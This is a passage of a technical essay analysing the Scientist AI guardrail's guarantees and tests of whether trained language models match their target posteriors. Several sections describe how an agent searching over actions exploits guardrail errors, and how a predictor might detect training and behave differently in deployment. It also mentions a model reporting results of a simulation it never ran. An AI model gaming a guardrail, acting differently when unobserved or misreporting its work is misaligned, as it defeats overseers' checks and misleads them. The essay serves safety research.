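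The same assumption lets a developer set a release threshold with a margin for error. If the developer wants to release an answer only when the posterior probability of harm is below 1%, and the error is at most 0.2 percentage points, the software can release answers with an estimate below 0.8%. This rule can fail only on queries where the error exceeds 0.2 percentage points. If those make up one query in 10,000, there could be 100 wrong releases in a million queries. But if hazardous queries also make up one in 10,000, the predictor could be wrong about all of them and still satisfy the bound.

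Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is distributional. After any finite amount of training, a predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail under conditions nobody had tested.

How much training helps on rare queries depends on how often training includes them. The objective averages a loss over a training distribution $\pi$. If the average error under $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$, the average error under the deployment distribution $\lambda$ is at most $\varepsilon\max(\lambda/\pi)$. If one kind of query makes up 1% of deployment but only a millionth of training, its ratio $\lambda/\pi$ is 10,000. Being completely wrong on those queries adds only a millionth to the average training error. The design requires a minimum training weight for safety-related queries as a group, which helps, but a rare hazard within the group may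 still get almost no weight.

The guardrail also needs more precision than an absolute error bound guarantees. Suppose releasing an answer raises the true probability of harm from one in a million to one in 1,000, an increase in log-odds of about 6.9. A predictor that assigns one in a million in both cases is off by less than 0.001, but its estimates show no increase. Total variation has the same weakness as a protection against rare disasters. Convergence eventually fixes the error for any particular hazard, but smaller probabilities require a smaller $\delta_t$.

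### Choosing the option that looks safest

Selection can make rare errors common among the decisions that count. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, all of them risky, and the software picks the one with the lowest estimated harm. The predictor rates the risks correctly except on one query in 10,000, chosen independently, where it reports almost no risk. The chance of at least one such error is

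$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx63\%.$$

Whenever the predictor misjudges any of the candidate actions, the software picks a misjudged one. The predictor is therefore wrong on 0.01% of queries but on 63% of chosen actions. Keeping the error rate on chosen actions below 1% would require an error rate of about one in a million on queries. An agent that keeps revising its plan until the guardrail accepts it also selects for the predictor's errors, even if nobody intends to search for them.

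Whether the convergence assumption covers this case depends on which queries $\lambda$ includes. Bengio and colleagues define $\lambda$ as the distribution of queries that the run-time process selects. If $\lambda$ includes the harm estimates for all 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.01%, and the assumption can nearly hold while the predictor misjudges most chosen actions. If $\lambda$ includes only a final query about the chosen action, the error rate is 63%, and the assumption requires this rate to fall to zero. The definition can therefore account for selection, but the assumption then requires much more than accuracy on typical queries.

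The distribution $\lambda$ stays fixed as training proceeds. But when the software selects actions using the predictor's own estimates, a change in the predictor also changes which queries reach the final check. Convergence on $\lambda$ therefore does not directly cover queries that change with the predictor's errors.

A separate predictor could make the final check. If its errors were independent and equally rare, both predictors would misjudge the chosen action only about 0.006% of the time. But two networks trained on the same data probably share many errors, and selection favors an action that both misjudge as strongly as one that only the first misjudges.

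### A bound on dangerous predictors

The safety argument addresses a different risk, that training might first pass through a predictor that systematically misleads people, even if it would eventually reach the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. They measure this increase over the whole deployment, using the exact posterior $P$. The definition therefore misses any hazard that $P$ misses because the data are insufficient.

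Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of predictors at random initialization, $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ training steps, and $D$ the set of dangerous predictors. Divide the possible values of the training loss into bands of equal width, so that predictors in a band $B$ are about equally far from the posterior. Two numbers describe the danger:

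- $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, so $\nu_0(D\mid B)\le R$ for every $B$.
- $C$ is the largest factor by which training enriches a band with dangerous predictors, so $\nu_t(D\mid B)\le C\,\nu_0(D\mid B)$ for every band and every step.

The proof adds up the bands:

$$\nu_t(D)=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(D\mid B)\le\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,C\,\nu_0(D\mid B)\le CR\sum_B\nu_t(B)=CR.$$

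For example, suppose training can enrich any band by a factor of up to 100.

| Loss band | Share of training runs now in the band | Dangerous at initialization, per billion | Dangerous after training, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 2 | at most 200 |
| Middle | 25% | 10 | at most 1,000 |
| Low | 70% | 1 | at most 100 |

Weighting the last column by the second gives at most 330 in a billion. The theorem's bound is $CR=100\times10$, or 1,000 in a billion, because it applies the worst band's fraction to every run. If $C$ were 100 million, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

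The theorem requires only that $C$ be finite, and that training never reach a set of predictors that had zero probability at initialization. If there are finitely many bands, these conditions are easy to meet, since some large enough $C$ always exists. The safety argument, however, depends on how small $CR$ is, which the proof does not establish.

| Claim | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
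| Confident errors become rare on deployment queries | Proved, if the predictor converges on those queries |
| The predictor converges on deployment queries | Assumed |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $CR$ | Proved, if $C$ limits enrichment |
| $R$ is tiny | Argued from the geometry of errors |
| $C$ is modest | Argued from the lack of a signal that rewards harm |
| The exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, to be checked for each deployment |
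| Statements of fact keep their intended meaning | Argued informally, left to experiment |

The argument needs the assumption about the exact posterior because a guardrail that limits the effect of each release does not automatically limit the total effect of many releases. If the increases added up, 100 releases that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, even with perfect inference. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but this requires knowing how the risks combine.

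### Why dangerous predictors might be rare, and might not

The case for a tiny $R$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical messages each, the predictor would have to make 10,000 mistakes in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

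An appendix expresses the idea geometrically, treating a predictor's error as an arrow that points in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each query. The error can cause harm only if an unusually large share of the arrow's squared length lies in the few dimensions that matter. With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, the average share is 1%, and the appendix's formula puts the chance of a 5% share below $10^{-89}$.

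Because a neural network answers different queries with shared parameters, its errors do not point in random directions. If one predictor in 1,000 consistently underrates the harm of gradual manipulation, then $R$ is at least about 0.001 in some band, however many messages the harm requires. According to the appendix, its estimate weakens if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary with little increase in the loss.

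Coordination can also come from outside the predictor, when an agent searches for its ordinary, scattered errors. Suppose the chatbot tries 1,000 versions of each message, and the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each version. The chance that it accepts at least one harmful version of a given message is 99.996%, and the chance that this happens for all 10,000 messages is about 65%. The paper's guarantee does not cover uncoordinated mistakes, adversarial queries or the safety of agents built around the predictor, so this example does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that the tiny figure does not apply to a guardrail that screens a capable, misaligned agent.

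The formal guardrail also withholds nothing when the network is untrained and $\alpha$ is well above zero. The appendix suggests starting with all log-odds near zero, so that a new network gives every harm a probability of about 50% rather than a low probability. This would help if the guardrail used an absolute limit, but the formal guardrail compares two log-odds, and when both are near zero, so is their difference. This may be harmless while the network only outputs its own uninformative answers. If developers used the same rule to screen the chatbot, an untrained network would approve every message, and $R$ could be close to 1. The appendix's more detailed bound treats each band separately, so it can exclude high-loss bands that training has passed.

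### Whether gradient descent keeps rare functions rare

For $C$, Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not select for dangerous predictors, because no signal rewards them. Any enrichment must come from accidental correlations between danger and things that affect training, such as the size of gradients or the curvature of the loss. Research on how networks learn partly tests this, because it compares the functions training finds with those random sampling would find.

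This comparison goes back to work on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which updates a network using small random batches of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) observes that with a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with the right settings, the points it visits approximate samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) relates SGD to Langevin dynamics, which can sample from a posterior, but the two match only if the gradient noise stays constant and is equally strong in every direction.

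*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) directly compares SGD's distribution over functions with a Bayesian posterior. That posterior is the distribution obtained by drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit all the training data. It corresponds to $\nu_0(\cdot\mid B)$, the distribution at initialization within the band $B$ of networks with perfect training accuracy, and unlike $P$ it is not a posterior about the world. The ratio of SGD's probability for a set of functions to this posterior's is therefore an enrichment factor of the kind $C$ must bound.

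In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers identified each function by its labels for 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ possibilities. They trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. In both cases, a few tens of functions held 90% of the probability, and a function's two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

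The agreement was weaker for uncommon functions. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 99.96% of the posterior samples but only 97.70% of the SGD runs. The other 2.3% of SGD runs ended in functions that never appeared among a million posterior samples. The total posterior probability of such unseen functions is roughly the fraction of posterior samples whose function appeared only once. The samples contained at most about 1,300 distinct functions, so this probability is at most about 0.13%. SGD was therefore at least about 17 times as likely as the posterior to produce one of these unseen functions. Part of that difference may come from the infinite-width approximation.

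If $R$ were one in a billion, a factor of 17 would be harmless, but a million samples are too few to measure the enrichment of a set that rare. Mingard and colleagues could not measure how often SGD finds functions with very low posterior probability, and they only conjecture that the pattern continues there. If the argument for a tiny $R$ is right, all dangerous predictors are among these functions.

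### A test in which training found unusual networks

Later experiments gave conflicting results on a related idea, the volume hypothesis. It holds that weight settings that fit the training data and also work well on new data take up far more space than those that fit only the training data, so almost any method of fitting the data would find them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this makes similar predictions to the Bayesian account of SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until one fit up to 32 training examples and found that it did worse on new data than a network trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and mostly found support for the hypothesis.

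In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied the range in between, using small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a random walk through the weight settings to estimate how many had each combination of training and test accuracy. Among settings with perfect training accuracy, they compared the most common test accuracy with the average that gradient descent reached. The results for the basic network follow.

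| Training examples | Handwritten digits, random | Handwritten digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap usually shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the typical network approaches the trained one with more data, which would reconcile the earlier findings.

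For the safety argument, the remaining gap between random networks and those trained by gradient descent matters more than the trend. The researchers report that the number of networks falls off rapidly on either side of the most common accuracy, so a random network that fits 600 digits will almost certainly score close to 75%. Gradient descent routinely reached 88.5%, so it must produce high-scoring networks far more often than random sampling does, even though the test labels played no part in training. The absence of a direct training signal therefore does not guarantee a modest $C$.

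More data may not reduce the enrichment either. Pakman and colleagues found that the distribution of accuracies became more sharply peaked with more data. If the logarithm of the number of networks falls in proportion to the square of the distance from the peak, the enrichment factor stays about the same when the gap in accuracy halves and the constant of proportionality quadruples. The factor can therefore remain huge even as the gap shrinks.

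The enrichment in this experiment was beneficial, plausibly because whatever helps a network learn the training digits also helps with new ones. Bengio and colleagues could reply that no similar link exists between honest prediction and coordinated deception. That may be true, but experiments on digits cannot establish it, because it is a claim about dangerous predictors. A more direct test would be to check whether, among predictors with the same loss, gradients, curvature or other features visible in training predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

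Two theoretical results also show that gradient training need not resemble random sampling. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network, when the network is wide compared with its depth. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a model in which SGD ends up on a line within a space of many parameters. The Bayesian posterior gives that line zero probability, so the KL divergence between the SGD distribution and the posterior is infinite in both directions.

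The result about the line shows how the theorem's condition on zero-probability sets could fail if we applied it to parameters. Bengio and colleagues apply it to predictors, where failure is less likely because many parameter settings can give the same predictor. A set of parameters with zero probability at initialization may still produce a set of predictors that had nonzero probability.

### Replies to objections, and the state of the experiments

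Bengio and colleagues address the objection that exact posteriors are intractable. On accuracy, they say their guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that developers can handle the remaining error by using wider margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. Averaging over the Explainer's proposals should also reduce the error. But a margin has to match the size of the error, and they leave measuring that uncertainty to future work. A predictor that is confidently wrong also won't withhold its answer because of uncertainty.

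Proponents of Scientist AI reply that an approximation error does not create a reward for steering the world. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that approximation would turn the predictor into an agent. It does not cover harm from ordinary mistakes, which an agent seeking approval could exploit even if the predictor has no goals.

They also consider the objection that a network might contain knowledge its answers do not reveal. Their design requires the predictor to reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent, so a false explanation should raise the loss. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, since some internal knowledge may never be expressed as a statement. They therefore also rely on the bound, arguing that a hidden planner would still have to produce coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. This answer depends on the same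 unmeasured $R$ and $C$.

The formal paper reports no experiments. It gives requirements for the system that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. Bengio launched LawZero, the organization developing the Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale.

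An empirical LawZero study by Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) bears indirectly on the argument. It found that language models can recognize certain kinds of noise in their own internal activity. One kind, dropout, is common in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to infer that it is being trained. A predictor that made this inference could give accurate answers in training and different ones in use. Its training loss would then fall in a low band, which would not show the change.

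## Tests that compare a trained model with its target

A model can have a good training loss and still be far from the posterior that a safety argument assumes. Developers who know the base model, the reward and $\beta$ can compare the model with that posterior more directly, because these determine the posterior up to the constant $Z$. The errors this comparison can find depend largely on where the tested outputs come from.

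### The residual test

For any output $x$, define the residual

$$\rho(x)=\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}-\frac{r(x)}{\beta}.$$

If $q$ is the target, the residual is $-\log Z$ for every output, by the formula for $p^*$. Conversely, if the residual is the same number $c$ for every output, then $q(x)=e^c\,p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. Since $q$ sums to one, $e^c$ must be $1/Z$, so $q$ is the target. The test therefore only needs to check whether the residual is constant, which doesn't require knowing $Z$.

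In the three-output example with $\beta=1$, suppose training ends at probabilities of 0.350, 0.649 and 0.001.

| Output | Base model | Target posterior | Trained model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.356 | 0.350 | −0.539 |
| b | 0.39 | 0.628 | 0.649 | −0.491 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.001 | −3.303 |

At the target, every residual would be −0.523. The trained model's reverse KL is only 0.013 nats, but the model gives output c 94% less probability than the target does. The difference between two outputs' residuals is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the model's odds between them are wrong. For b and c the difference is 2.81, a factor of about 17, so the model's odds of b over c are 649 to 1 instead of the target's 39 to 1.

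A developer who tests 100 of the trained model's own outputs has a 10% chance of drawing c at least once. Without c, the model would seem to pass, because the residuals of a and b differ by only 0.05. With 300 outputs, the chance of drawing c is 26% from the trained model and 95% from the base model. The test set should therefore include outputs from both models.

Running the test on a language model involves collecting several answers to one prompt, adding up each answer's token log-probabilities under both models, and subtracting $r/\beta$ from the difference to get a residual. Each prompt has its own $Z$, so only residuals for the same prompt are comparable. The log-probabilities must also be those of the distribution that users sample from, which changes if the software lowers the temperature or discards unlikely tokens.

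The $\beta$ in the configuration file may differ from the one that defines the target. GRPO, for example, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, that standard deviation is 0.3, and a nominal $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.03.

An experiment on mathematics training shows why it matters which model the outputs come from. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, continued training Qwen2.5-Math-7B from its best checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. After 100 steps, runs with a larger $\beta$ had a much smaller reverse KL from the reference, which averages over the trained model's own answers. The forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, fell far more slowly as $\beta$ increased. The experiment measured distance from the reference rather than from a target posterior, but in both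 cases one can learn little from a model's own answers about the answers it has stopped giving.

Base-model samples may also be insufficient, because at small $\beta$ the target can put most of its mass on answers that the base model almost never writes. The residual is valid for any text, so developers can add human solutions, other models' answers, or answers forced to begin in an unusual way. Even if the residuals are equal on all of these, they may differ on untested outputs. The test also cannot detect a faulty reward, since a model that matches a bad target exactly will pass.

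### Bounds on the normalizing constant

Measuring the total error requires $\log Z$. The identity that Dymetman and others use to link the objective $J$ to the posterior can be rearranged as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)=\log Z-\frac{J(q)}{\beta}.$$

Developers can estimate $J/\beta$ from the model's own samples, because it is the negative of the average residual. If $L\le\log Z\le U$, the reverse KL lies between $L-J/\beta$ and $U-J/\beta$. In the example, $J/\beta$ is 0.510, so bounds of 0.520 and 0.530 on $\log Z$ would place the reverse KL between 0.010 and 0.020 nats.

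Both bounds can come from importance weights. For outputs drawn from $q$, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}{q(x)}=e^{-\rho(x)},$$

and its average is exactly $Z$. The logarithm of an average of $K$ weights is, on average, at most $\log Z$, because the logarithm curves downward. Replacing one of the $K$ samples with an exact sample from the target gives an upper bound on average. With $K=1$, the two bounds are $\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(q\|p^*)$ and $\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q)$, or 0.510 and 0.553 in the example. Larger values of $K$ bring them together.

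*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) introduced a way to obtain such bounds on simulated data. The exact sample comes from the simulation. If a program draws a hidden cause from the prior and then generates data from it, that cause is an exact posterior sample given those data. The same method works for a language model that has to fill a gap in a text. If developers sample a whole text from the base model and hide the middle, the hidden middle is an exact sample given the rest. For a reward that developers have chosen, they can get exact samples by rejection sampling from the base model if acceptable outputs are common enough.

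*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) extended these bounds to language models. The method generates $K$ texts in parallel. After each token, it estimates how promising each unfinished text is, copies promising ones and drops others. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of $Z$, and the logarithm of this estimate gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, one of the $K$ texts is an exact target sample, and the method always keeps at least one copy of it. The sum of the forward and reverse KL between the method's samples and the target is at most the gap between the bounds.

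One experiment used the bounds to compare six training methods on a 33-million-parameter story model. The target was the model's story distribution reweighted by a classifier's probability that a story was toxic. PPO, which minimizes reverse KL, had the lowest reverse KL of the six, at 0.98 nats, but its forward KL was 1.32. A method that minimizes forward KL had a reverse KL of 1.09 and a forward KL of 1.12. On a task of filling gaps in text, PPO had a reverse KL of 19.4 nats and a forward KL of 14.1, compared with 13.3 and 4.9 for the forward-KL method. Even a reverse KL of 0.98 nats is a large error for safety purposes, since it allows an event with a target probability of one in a million to happen about 9% of the time.

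A lower bound on $\log Z$ can be enough to show that the trained model is at least a certain distance from the target. In the three-output example, averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over 10,000 base-model draws estimates $\log Z$ with a typical error of 0.005, which is precise enough to suggest that $J/\beta$ is below $\log Z$. When high-reward outputs are rare in the base model, this estimate is usually too low. Another of Zhao and colleagues' tests accepted only stories with at least a 99% chance of being toxic, and ordinary importance sampling from the base model generally found none.

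### Why a model's own samples look reassuring

Suppose a model reproduces half of the target's probability mass in the right proportions and almost never samples from the other half. Every output it produces is twice as likely as it should be, so every importance weight is $Z/2$. The estimate of $\log Z$ therefore has no visible noise, but it is 0.69 nats too low. A developer who trusted this estimate would calculate a reverse KL of zero, when the true value is 0.69 nats.

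*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in a comparison of 12 sampling methods. One target had 40 equally likely modes in 50 dimensions and a true $\log Z$ of zero. The simplest method, which fits a single bell-shaped distribution, had a lower bound of −3.690. This is almost exactly $-\log 40$, as we would expect if the method had found one mode and fitted it well. It was the second-best lower bound of the 12, and the method with the best one had also lost modes. The diffusion-based methods avoided mode collapse, but their lower bounds ranged from −13 to −185, partly because the bound is looser for such methods. Exact samples from the target revealed that the simplest method had missed modes, because its upper bound was 164 nats.

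Combining two estimates of $Z$ shows how much mass is missing. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the average of $w$ over the model's samples by the average of $1/w$ over target samples. In the half-covered example, these averages are $Z/2$ and $1/Z$, so the product is 0.5, the share of the target that the model covers. In a physics simulation with two symmetric modes, a model that had dropped one mode scored about 0.5. On a larger system, models trained with reverse KL missed most of the target and their scores fell towards zero, while models trained with forward KL kept most of their coverage.

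The effective sample size summarizes how unequal the weights are. For $K$ samples it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $K$ when all weights are the same. In the three-output example, 100 samples from the trained model give an effective sample size of 99.9 if c does not appear, which happens 90% of the time. If c appears once, its weight of 27 reduces the figure to about 36. With 100 exact target samples, the chance of including c rises from 10% to 80%. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) likewise warns that the effective sample size is insensitive to lost modes when it is computed from the model's samples, and that the version based on target samples can be very costly.

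### Letting a Markov chain check the answers

Statisticians often run several chains and compare them, commonly using R-hat, which is $\sqrt{(W+B)/W}$, where $W$ is the average variance of some quantity within each chain and $B$ is the variance of the chains' averages. For language models, the quantity could be reward, length or log-probability. Suppose it averages 0 in one mode and 5 in another, with a variance of 1 inside each. If ten chains all stay in the first mode, R-hat is about 1.00, which passes even though the chains have missed the second mode. If one of the ten is in the second mode, R-hat is 1.87, far above the usual limit of 1.01. Agreement between chains is therefore informative only if they start in very different places.

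One step of a Metropolis–Hastings chain can also test a trained model. For each answer in a large set from the model, the step proposes an alternative drawn from the base model and applies the acceptance rule. This step leaves the target distribution unchanged, so if the model matches the target, the distribution of its answers should not change either. In the three-output example, one step raises the share of c from 0.10% to 1.04%. The test needs only rewards and samples, so it works even when the trained model's probabilities are unavailable.

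The test fails when the base model rarely proposes the missing answers. At small $\beta$, the rule also rejects nearly every alternative with a lower reward, so the answers barely change whether or not the model matches the target.

### Planting a mode before training

Developers can find a missing mode more easily if they choose a feature to track in advance. They pick a recognizable feature that appears in a known share of the base model's good answers, such as proof by induction, and check that the reward does not depend on it. If no suitable feature exists, they can first fine-tune the base model to produce one at a chosen rate and use the result as $p_0$. Exact conditioning would preserve the feature's share among equally rewarded answers. In the three-output example, c makes up 2.5% of the rewarded outputs under the base model but 0.15% after training, so 1,000 rewarded answers from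 the trained model would contain only one or two instances of c instead of about 25.

A different planted output can test the cap on growth. Suppose only one output earns a reward of 1, and its base probability is 1%. At $\beta=1$, it would appear about 27 times in a thousand samples under exact conditioning and about 100 times under the biased GRPO update, a difference far too large to be chance. A developer can check the gradient by running the real training code on this small problem before paying for a large run.

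Blessing and colleagues score how evenly samples cover a target's known modes, from 0 when all samples fall in one mode to 1 when they are spread evenly. On one target, a distribution over small images of clothing with ten classes as the modes, the single-mode method scored 0.000 and the best methods scored about 0.62. Yet the single-mode method did much better on the usual accuracy measure, the error in the estimate of $\log Z$. Its estimate was off by 34 nats, while those of three of the best-covering methods were off by about 1,500 to 1,900.

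Random noise can land in every mode, so high coverage does not mean that the samples are good. A planted mode also shows only whether training preserved that particular mode. For example, training may preserve a set phrase at the end of an answer, which depends on a few tokens, while eliminating an unusual strategy that affects the whole answer.

### Testing posteriors over hypotheses

The Scientist AI proposal relies on a posterior over hypotheses about the world. Researchers can test whether a model approximates such a posterior by inventing problems whose exact posteriors they can compute. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this with fictional protein classes in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They gave the model the prior, the full statistical rules and the results of up to six experiments, and asked it for the probability of each of eight classes. They compared its answers with the exact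 posteriors using forward KL, which penalizes ruling out a class too early.

Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested diverged substantially from the exact posterior after a few experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it had a KL divergence close to zero. On a harder version with no closed-form answer, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly determined that it needed a simulation but sometimes reported results from one it had not run. When it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and its KL divergence was again close to zero. These results show that current models can carry out Bayesian updates when given the prior and the likelihood, but not that a model's own prior is sensible or that fine-tuning acts like conditioning.

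Simulation-based calibration checks an inference procedure when the exact posterior is unavailable. The tester draws a true parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the procedure on the data, and ranks the true value among several draws from the procedure's approximate posterior. With nine draws there are ten possible ranks, and exact inference makes them equally likely. An overconfident procedure gives the true value very low or very high ranks too often.

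*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) states a related identity, that the average posterior variance equals the average squared error of the posterior mean. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both are 0.0139 after ten flips. A model that counts every flip twice has an average posterior variance of 0.0073 but an average squared error of 0.0145.

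A procedure that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes both checks, so developers also need to test whether the procedure learns from data. Falck and colleagues add that their identity applies to data simulated from the prior, which may not resemble real observations.

### Martingale tests and changes of order

A Bayesian predictor cannot expect its own imagined data to change its mind in a particular direction. Suppose someone with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen three heads and one tail. The probability of heads is 2/3. After an imagined head it would be 5/7, and after an imagined tail 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

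$$\frac23\times\frac57+\frac13\times\frac47=\frac23.$$

Under the martingale property, a predictor's average prediction after an imagined observation, drawn from its own predictions, equals its current prediction. A predictor that squares the odds, as sharpening a model would, violates this property. It starts at 80% and averages 81.8% after one imagined coin flip, so it becomes more confident without any new evidence.

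Falck and colleagues gave six language models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, some observations, had each model generate many continuations, and compared its average predictions early and late in them. After 50 simulated coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor for 25 further flips, but GPT-4 did not. Over 100 further flips, models often fell outside that range. In the main experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the exact answer in other settings.

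A model can fail on long continuations simply because it loses track of the task. If it has a 0.5% chance of doing so at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 12% over 25 steps and 39% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers. The models they tested predicted directly, without the reasoning that helped so much in Filbry and colleagues' experiments.

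A model can pass the test and still be inaccurate. One that always predicts heads with probability 99%, whatever it observes, satisfies the martingale property. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then stabilized. On one benchmark, estimates from these sequences were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the question once in the usual way. Starting each sequence with five independent answers reduced the drift and restored the accuracy. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy on that benchmark rose from 13 to 20 percentage points, while two other measures of forecast quality improved.

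Other tests use real arguments or evidence instead of imagined data. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change as the model reasons. If beliefs above 50% tend to rise and those below tend to fall, the model is probably entrenching its first impression. A model could also fail because its starting belief was badly calibrated, since real-world evidence should move an underconfident forecaster in a predictable direction.

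*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between a model's updates and those implied by Bayes' rule, and finds that it rises with model size and capability. Correlation doesn't change when every update is scaled by the same factor, so a model that always moves half as far as it should still gets a perfect score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that agreement between a model's updates and Bayes' rule worsens over long interactions.

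A simpler test is to change the order of the evidence. If the order carries no information, exact inference gives the same prediction for every order. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, and that they are Bayesian only on average over different orders. A developer should therefore compare the predictions for individual orders, because averaging them would hide the differences.

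The same test works for training. One copy trains on reward 1 and then reward 2, another trains in the reverse order, and the test compares the log-probabilities that the two final models give to the same texts. With fixed rewards and exact updates, the differences would all be zero, so the test does not require $Z$. Repeating one order with different random seeds shows how much of the difference is noise. The insecure-code experiments did not include a reverse-order run. Two identical final models could still both be wrong, for example if both had collapsed to the same answer.

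### What the model's own samples cannot show

Suppose a trained model gives some region of outputs a probability of one in a million. A developer who draws 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of seeing nothing from that region. The target could put 1% of its mass there or 99%, depending on rewards the developer has never evaluated. If no sample lands in the region, the sampled texts, their probabilities, their rewards and their residuals would be the same in both cases, so the developer could not use them to tell the cases apart. Drawing more samples shrinks the region that can go undetected but never eliminates it.

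Sampling from the trained model can put an upper bound on how often it produces harmful output. If $N$ independent samples contain no harmful output, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/N$ on the prompts tested. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at this confidence takes about three million harmless samples. The test does not show whether the model's outputs are as varied as the target's, or how the model behaves on other prompts.

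Cost and timing suggest the following order for the tests.

1. Before training, write down the base model, the reward and the effective $\beta$. If the reference model will change or there is no KL penalty, there may be no fixed posterior to test against.
2. Run the training code on a problem with a few outputs and compare the result with the exact posterior. This can reveal gradient bias cheaply.
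3. Choose the planted modes and measure their rates in the base model.
4. After training, compare residuals on outputs from the trained model, the base model and other sources. Stop here if they already show an unacceptable error.
5. Apply one Metropolis–Hastings step to the model's answers, and count the planted modes.
6. Bound $\log Z$, using exact target samples wherever rejection sampling is affordable.
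7. Repeat training with the stages in reverse order if the safety argument depends on order independence.

A good sequence for testing a posterior over hypotheses is to start with problems that have known answers, then change the order of the evidence, and finish with martingale tests, because they are the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons.

If a model fails, exact target samples can also help locate the cause. A tester can fine-tune a copy of the model on these samples and measure the copy's reverse KL to the target. If it is lower than the original's, the model family contains a better model, so at least the difference came from the optimizer or the gradient. If it is not lower, the cause remains uncertain, because fine-tuning may also have stopped short of the best model in the family.
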